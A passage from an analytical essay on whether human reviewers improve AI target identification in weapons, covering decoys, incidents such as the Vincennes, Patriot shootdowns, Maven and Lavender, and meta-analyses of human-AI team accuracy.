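They also found that brain responses to targets and non-targets differed even when volunteers followed a false cue, and concluded that the volunteers' visual systems had identified the object correctly. But every false cue put a blue marker on a target or a red one on a non-target, so the difference could be a response to the marker's colour.

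### What a reviewer needs to see

Some reviewers see only a symbol on a map with a label and a confidence score. They can reject a label that makes no sense in that location, such as a tank in a lake. But they can't see tyres on an aircraft's wing or tell that a launcher is made of plywood, and an enemy will put a decoy where a real launcher might be. So these reviewers add little protection against deception beyond what they know from other sources.

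Showing the reviewer the original image helps most against alterations aimed at the software. It helps much less against a good decoy, because the decoy looks like a real target in the image. Even when the image is accurate, the machine's label can bias the reviewer's judgment, as it did for the volunteers in the drone task. Asking for the reviewer's judgment before showing the label would avoid that problem but take more time.

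A reviewer usually needs independent sensor data to expose a good decoy. A wooden launcher may look real from above but give off no engine heat, send no radio messages and never fire.

Viewing time also matters. The altered photographs had their clearest effect on people who saw them for a fraction of a second. The volunteers in the drone task had 2.5 seconds, and nobody has shown how much better they would have done with 30 seconds. More time would presumably help them identify an undisguised object in poor light, but it wouldn't help them recognize a fake launcher that looks real on video.

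**Knowledge of the context** can also help, as in the earlier example of a captured vehicle. The pilot over Kosovo saw Serbian troops drive captured civilian vehicles from village to village to carry out ethnic cleansing. Software that detected only the cars would have labelled them civilian. NATO's rules still barred him from attacking the vehicles, even though he knew who was inside.

Reviewers need some sign that a case is unusual, or they will either trust the machine throughout or overrule it too often. People may not be much better than software at spotting unusual cases. In *DistortBench* (2026), a test of identifying what is wrong with an image, the majority vote of a group of people was right 65.7% of the time, the best of 18 vision-language models 61.9%, and the average person 60.2%. The majority vote covered only 233 images, so its lead could be due to chance. A program could perhaps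 monitor the images and alert a person when one looks wrong.

### More sensors, several models or a machine that abstains

An army could try to get the same protection without a person by adding a different kind of sensor. This is probably the best answer to simple decoys, since it is harder to build a fake launcher that looks right, gives off heat and reflects radar like a real one. However, it is not a complete answer. For example, *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) describes decoys released by Russian ballistic missiles that give off both radio signals and heat, to mislead radars and heat-seeking interceptors at once. Public tests of software that combines sensors to detect camouflage are also recent. *MCOD*, the first challenging benchmark for finding camouflaged objects with multispectral cameras, dates from 2025.

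**Using several models** helps if they make different mistakes, but models often share weaknesses. Elsayed and colleagues tested their altered photographs on two networks they had not used to design the alterations, including one trained to resist such attacks. The alterations still worked 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the subject of the photograph and the condition. Similar models could therefore all agree on a wrong answer. A person with time to look is a better check on this threat than another model of the same type.

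A classifier can abstain, or give no answer, when an image looks unfamiliar. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian vehicle classifier that abstained on 2.4% of minivans in familiar data and 25% in unfamiliar data. The increase was appropriate because the classifier was worse at recognising minivans in the unfamiliar data.

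Other systems are much less consistent. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), four trained versions of a radar-image classifier flagged between 45% and 94% of the same 1,345 images as unfamiliar, even though such classifiers identified those images very well on average. An army using that flag to decide when to call an operator could needlessly send the operator most of the workload. Like referral, abstaining misses errors made with high confidence.

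Abstaining also doesn't settle what should happen next. If the weapon holds fire, fewer civilians are at risk from its mistakes, but an enemy can protect a real launcher just by making it look strange. If the machine refers the case to a person, that person may need another sensor or more time.

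## The record of weapons and targeting systems in use

Combat combines fatigue, fear, bad weather and deception in ways no laboratory can reproduce. But armies keep most of their combat records secret, and the cases that become public are mostly disasters. Two of the best-documented, both in air defence, went wrong in opposite ways.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The crew had misidentified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

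The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and was sending a civilian identification code. It was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired, but operators were reporting it below 8,000 feet and descending. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what they read.

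The large displays showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small separate readout. Operators had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, so retellings often oversimplify when they suggest that the screens plainly showed a climbing airliner. The military code that first suggested an F-14 may have been real. The inquiry thought an operator had probably left his identification equipment aimed at the airfield, where it picked up a different aircraft. Some later analysts add that the airliner's track number changed during the incident and that the old number went to a US aircraft descending far away.

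The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, so a person could judge correctly from much the same data.

The USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 is weak evidence about autonomous identification, because the ship's Aegis system supplied the tracks and people decided what they were. An autonomous system would have spared the airliner if its rules were to hold fire on any climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but would also have shot it down if its rules were to fire at any aircraft that approached from Iran and didn't answer radio warnings.

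### Patriot batteries, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's operators accepted the classification.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it information about air traffic over a wider area. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

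On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), nobody gave an order to fire. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew seem to have thought that the system needed their approval to fire, but in practice they could only veto a launch.

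The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with at least eight clear successes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign. Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which sounds excellent. But those two aircraft also made up 2 of the 11 targets in these engagements, or 18%, because enemy missiles were so rare. (Many sorties never came near a Patriot, and others passed several, so the first figure is very rough.)

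A fully autonomous Patriot would presumably also have fired in both shootdowns, so the crews added no protection in these cases. They may have done so in others, but the published findings don't count how often operators correctly held fire after a false classification.

### How well Project Maven recognises targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes them to people for approval.

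The best-known accuracy figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. There seems to be no newer public comparison. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept, cites older figures recently published in Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%.

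These percentages come without the false-alarm rates needed to calculate how well either the soldiers or the software distinguished tanks from other objects. There is also no score for soldiers using Maven. If 60% is the software's overall accuracy, the override formula implies that an operator would improve on it by being only a little more than 1.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

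The figure is also nearly three years old, and the software changes quickly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried the system in exercises and developers then revised it. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. People can therefore make a useful contribution without overriding individual identifications.

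Maven's clearest benefit is speed. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. One targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Neither source gives the accuracy of these faster decisions.

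### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use. It reports that the software reached US special forces at a Somali airbase in December 2017. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes for the two years before and after that date. The deaths per strike are calculated from its counts.

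| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the second period would have had about 60 deaths, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, could easily be due to chance.

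Other changes could also explain the increase. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Strikes were also already increasing. Amnesty International counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to figures published in the Mail & Guardian, so the steepest growth came before Maven could have had much effect.

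The investigation acknowledges these problems. According to Bot Mutiny, the investigation calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software. The data support its more careful claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Maven could have contributed to the deaths even if it was accurate. If software helps a unit find twice as many possible targets and people approve them with the same error rate as before, twice as many civilians die. The software may have been most accurate in Somalia, because its developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

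The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. US Africa Command had earlier rejected similar allegations about Somalia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports the command's claim that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians.

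Even a perfect before-and-after study could show only augmentation, because it would include no score for Maven working alone.

### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, says that most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

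A survivor named Barakat told NPR, the US public radio network, that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and someone wrongly judged it to be a threat. The published account omits whether Maven labelled the vehicle as hostile, what the commander could see, and how long he had to decide. Without the software, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. A better detector therefore gives people more objects to judge, and they can misjudge them.

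### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that, according to six unnamed intelligence officers, the Israeli army's Lavender system used AI to rate how likely Palestinians in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army relied on it heavily after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

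The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No public inquiry has settled the conflict between these accounts.

If the officers are right, 90% is a rare published figure for a targeting system's own accuracy. It is the share of people flagged by the system who really were militants, so it does not measure how many militants the system missed. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the people who checked the sample may have used the same kind of intelligence as the software.

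The reported check, that the target was male, is unusual because it could hardly make identification worse. Nearly all the militants were men, so rejecting women would almost never discard a correct identification. But the check would also catch few errors. It would miss all the cases the officers described in which a suspect had given his phone to a son or brother.

Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Reviewing them for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, roughly a month's work for 40 analysts. An army could find 40 analysts, so 20-second reviews would reflect how much it valued checking at least as much as a shortage of time. Longer reviews would help only if the analysts had information that could expose a mistake.

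### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed 156 people, including 120 schoolchildren. The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

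Several independent investigations concluded that the United States carried out the strike. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the school building was the intended point of impact. The US government has not accepted responsibility. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), a July Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, quotes Trump as saying "I don't think it was us." It also cites an unnamed US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

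The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Iran school strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review. In November the Pentagon said its investigation was still going on.

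The explanations for the mistake come from press reports that mostly rely on unnamed officials:

- The New York Times reported in March that preliminary findings pointed to outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.
- CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users the information was out of date, and that people had ignored the warnings.
- Bloomberg reported in September that officials blamed a series of preventable failures, including gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

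The US military used the Maven Smart System, then paired with Anthropic's language model Claude, to help find and prioritise targets in the campaign. No published inquiry has established that either one proposed the school as a target or misidentified it. Bloomberg's report is the strongest evidence that AI contributed, but it doesn't show what the software did in this case.

If old data caused the strike, adding a reviewer who read the same record would have done little good, because the person and the software would have shared the error, as in the theoretical cases where both work from the same blurred outline. A recent satellite image could have exposed the error, because the building had brightly painted walls and a sports pitch. If CNN's account is right, the strike also went wrong partly because people dismissed a correct warning from a machine, which is the opposite of the usual story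 about AI in this strike.

### Ukrainian drones that lose their radio link

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Ukraine's drones raise a different problem, because jamming can prevent humans from supervising the last part of an attack.

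Small attack drones usually send video to a pilot, who steers them into the target. Russian jamming often breaks the link as the drone descends. Developers have therefore added software that lets the drone follow a target without a link once the pilot has marked it on the screen. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 CSIS analysis that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

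These figures measure whether the drone reached its target, not whether the target was what the pilot thought. In most such systems a person still identifies the target, so they aren't fully autonomous in the sense used here. But the pilot loses the chance to change the decision. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly the last 500 metres. In that time a civilian car might pull alongside, or the software might switch to following a similar vehicle, and nobody could stop the attack.

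In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone said the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had attacked on a small scale without human oversight. There is no public error rate for those attacks, so we can't tell from them whether the drone identified targets better or worse than a pilot would have.

A pilot with a working link might be more accurate than the software, but once jamming cuts the link, a commander's only options are to let the drone continue or to have it break off and probably be lost. For a drone attacking a tank in open country, the risk of continuing may be small. In a town, a commander might reasonably require the drone to break off if it loses its link.

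### What operational records leave out

Scoring any of these systems requires knowing who or what it hit, and the parties often disagree about that. Africa Command claimed no civilian deaths in more than 100 strikes, while Airwars counted dozens, so their figures would give very different error rates for many of the same attacks. The Intercept (2019) found that some of the command's internal reports dismissing allegations raised doubts about how it decided who was a civilian. Less than three weeks after claiming no civilian deaths, the command acknowledged that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians. It stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, according to *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

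When an analyst correctly rejects a proposal to bomb a bus, the decision seldom makes the news, whereas a wrongly approved strike leaves wreckage and witnesses. One correct refusal that did become famous was in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of US missiles was false. Such cases are too few to estimate the value of human review.

Suppose software proposes 150 targets and reviewers approve 100, of which 90 are real. If all 50 rejected proposals were civilian, review raised the share of real targets from 60% to 90%. If 45 of the 50 were real, the software's proposals were already 90% real, and review discarded 45 real targets without raising that share. An outside investigator who saw only the 100 strikes would find the same 10 mistakes in both cases.

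An army could compare software alone with a human-machine team without letting the software attack unsupervised, which would be unethical just to learn its error rate. For every object, including the rejected ones, the army could record the software's answer and the reviewer's first judgment separately, as the Stockholm screening study did with each reader's answer. It could then follow a random sample of rejected objects with another sensor to find out what they were. The Vincennes inquiry could contradict the crew's account of the airliner only because Aegis had kept a recording.

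## Pooled results across experiments

Combat records rarely allow a comparison between a human-machine team and the same machine working alone, and each laboratory or clinical experiment covers only one or a few tasks. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many experiments to show whether a pattern holds across tasks and how much it varies.

Early reviews compared people with formulas. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* and found that the formula almost always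 did at least as well as the person. These comparisons help in choosing between a person and a formula, but they don't show how well a person does after seeing the formula's answer.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

One experiment may report the share of correct answers and another the average error of a price forecast. To combine them, researchers convert each result to a common measure such as Hedges' g:

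g = (team's average score − baseline's average score) ÷ spread of scores between participants

The spread is a standard deviation, and g includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

If a team averages 88%, its machine averages 92%, and the spread is 10 points, g is −0.4. If the participants were more alike, with a spread of 5 points, the same 4-point loss would give a g of −0.8. So a g further from zero doesn't always mean a larger change in accuracy. With equal spreads, g is also the same for an improvement from 60% to 64% as for one from 95% to 99%, although the second removes four fifths of the errors. If an experiment measured only overall accuracy, g can't show whether the team missed more targets or raised more false alarms.

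### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis limited to experiments that scored the person alone, the machine alone and the team. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the meta-analysis pools 370 results.

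| Team compared with | All 370 results | Machine better alone (249) | Person better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| The machine | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

Teams clearly beat people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people. This figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies are more likely to be published when they show AI helping people.

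The best-known result, −0.23, shows that teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the machine. An army deciding whether to add a person to an autonomous system needs the comparison with the machine alone, which is in the middle row. Over all the experiments, teams did slightly better than the machine alone, though the difference could be due to chance (the plausible range is −0.03 to 0.62). That average combines large gains when the person was better than the machine with losses when the machine was better.

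The type of task mattered too. When people chose between options or gave a number, as in target identification, teams did worse than the better of the human or machine alone by 0.27. In tasks such as writing, teams did better by 0.19, though this difference could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the machine's answer, or how confident the machine was, made no significant difference.

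### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues use two experiments to illustrate how it matters whether the human or the machine is better alone. The experiments come from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, and the machine was equally accurate in both.

| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
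| Naming bird species | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Malone making the same argument.

The details of the experiments complicate the pooled results. Cabrera and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned about 25 to each condition. Each person judged 30 items. The "machine" was a set of prepared answers, right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. Some participants saw only these answers. Others also saw a warning on the difficult items, for example that the machine was 20% accurate on reviews of that type.

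The team scores in the table match those of the groups that got these warnings. Participants who saw only the machine's answers were not significantly more accurate overall than unaided people on either task, and they did worse than unaided people on two similar species of woodpecker. So the 90% score for birds is probably due in large part to the warnings, and it doesn't show that skilled people work out for themselves when to distrust a machine.

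The fake-review experiment is also a poor example of people not knowing when to trust the machine, because participants saw warnings about its accuracy. A review is either real or fake, so someone who reversed the machine's answer whenever the warning put its accuracy below 50% would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews. Participants had this information but scored only 69%.

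In a third task, people sorted satellite images into types of landscape. Working alone, they were right about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for the machine. Neither the machine's answers nor the warnings improved their accuracy significantly. People who outperform a machine therefore don't necessarily benefit from working with it, although with groups of 25, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

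### Does skill bring better judgment about when to trust the machine?

Signal detection theory gives the explanation some support. Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions with a machine that is right 73% of the time. Both keep their own answer on the half of the items where they feel surer, and follow the machine on the rest. If all errors are independent and the evidence is normally distributed, the results are:

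| | Person who is 81% accurate | Person who is 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy when surer | 93% | 58% |
| Own accuracy when less sure | 69% | 52% |
| Team | 83% | 66% |
| Better of the two alone | 81% | 73% |

The skilled person's confidence is more informative, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. But the weaker person loses accuracy mainly by keeping any of their own answers, since even their surer ones are right less often than the machine's. Both people keep some of their own answers, which helps only the one who is better than the machine. The pattern in the meta-analysis could therefore arise because people rely on themselves about equally, whether or not they are better than the machine. If so, telling weak operators how their accuracy compares with the machine's might help more than teaching them to judge individual cases.

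The gain may instead depend on whether people and machines make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested this with people's and models' answers about photographs. Pairs whose errors were less correlated than a threshold from the paper's theory gained 4.2% on average from being combined. The other pairs gained 0.3%, which could be due to chance. This doesn't rule out an effect of skill, so an army would need to measure both skill and error correlation.

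### Why the better of the two is a demanding baseline

A manager can choose the better of a person and a machine only if they know which one is better. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the machine was 90% accurate. A manager who believed that would have used the machine to name birds and achieved 73% accuracy instead of the 81% that people achieved.

Averaged over the bird and review tasks, people alone were 68% accurate and the machine alone was 73% accurate. Using whichever was better at each task would give 77%, and the teams averaged nearly 80%. These two tasks are unusually favorable to teams, which on average did worse across all the experiments than the better of people or machine alone. But a team can be a reasonable choice for an army that doesn't know whether its analysts or its software will do better in the next war.

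The baseline is also slightly too high because it uses the higher of two scores, which chance is more likely to have raised. Suppose a person and a machine are both truly 80% accurate, but chance typically moves each test score by 3 points. The higher score will average about 81.7%, so a team that is also 80% accurate will appear about 1.7 points worse. This probably matters little when either the person or the machine is much more accurate than the other.

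Neither point helps an army that can test its analysts and software on the same labelled objects beforehand, because it would then know which was better, at least in the conditions it tested. If the software were clearly better, the relevant figure from the meta-analysis would be the loss of about 0.5.

### How far the averages apply to target identification

The results varied widely between experiments. When teams were compared with the better of the human or the machine alone, about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance differences between participants. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and about 40% are gains. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular targeting system.

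Results for similar tasks don't settle the matter, because target identification belongs to several groups that point in different directions:

| Type of experiment | Team against the better of the two | Team against the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with images | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Choosing among categories | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Yes-or-no answers | −0.53 | −0.17 |

An analyst's task of naming the type of vehicle in a photograph resembles the tasks in the first two rows, where teams clearly beat the machine. Approving or rejecting a strike proposal is a yes-or-no task, and teams did not clearly beat the machine on tasks of that kind. The groups also differ in other ways, such as how good the machines were, so the form of the answer may not explain the difference in results.

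The experiments were also unlike military work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers. Every result came from an artificial laboratory or online setting, and no participant had to do a second task at the same time. Only 2 of the 370 results involved a machine that acts unless a person vetoes it. Crowd workers produced 164 of the results. Some tasks, such as detecting fake reviews, involved deception, but the meta-analysis didn't examine what happens when an opponent adapts to the machine.

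In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early version of the paper objected that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes settings to catch rare, serious mistakes, which average performance doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this may be a reason to include a person, and suggested measures that weight errors by their seriousness. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that people catch rare mistakes, and the laboratory evidence on rare machine errors gives some reason to doubt that they do.

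### Dividing the work and learning from feedback

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. In one, the machine classified the images on which its estimated confidence was higher than the person's, and passed the rest to the person. The team scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the machine. In another, physical therapists corrected the machine's information about a patient before it made an assessment, which raised its accuracy from 87% to 93%. In the third, on writing summaries, people did best alone. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work generally helps.

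Most participants also had little chance to learn when the machine was wrong. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people the correct answers as they worked. On average, teams with this feedback beat the better of human or machine alone by 0.12, while teams without it fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. When people also saw explanations, the gap widened to a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it.

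A plausible reason why explanations made no difference overall is that people may need feedback to learn which ones to believe. But no experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. The result would also be hard to apply in war, where such feedback is scarce.

### Results with newer AI

The losses in the first meta-analysis seemed to be shrinking. Teams fell short of the better of the human or machine working alone by 0.56 in 2020 and 0.47 in 2021, but about matched it in 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that the overall loss disappears in the later studies.

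That trend did not hold for generative AI, which includes language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams beat people working alone by 0.53 but fell short of the person or machine, whichever did better alone, by 0.35. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 of the results included a score for the machine working alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether the team beat the machine.

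Teams did better in experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI. This finding draws on more evidence than the three earlier experiments and somewhat strengthens the case for dividing tasks, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish cause. The analysis also excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so it applies less to conventional target recognition software than to language models that help to prioritise targets.

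*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) found the same pattern in medicine. Across 8,723 readings in six clinical settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone every time. In a programming test, people and AI together did better than either alone. The AI solved 0.67% of the problems, people solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. A machine that nearly always fails alone can still help with a long task, because a person can use the parts it gets right. A reviewer who must accept or reject a single label has much less chance to do that.
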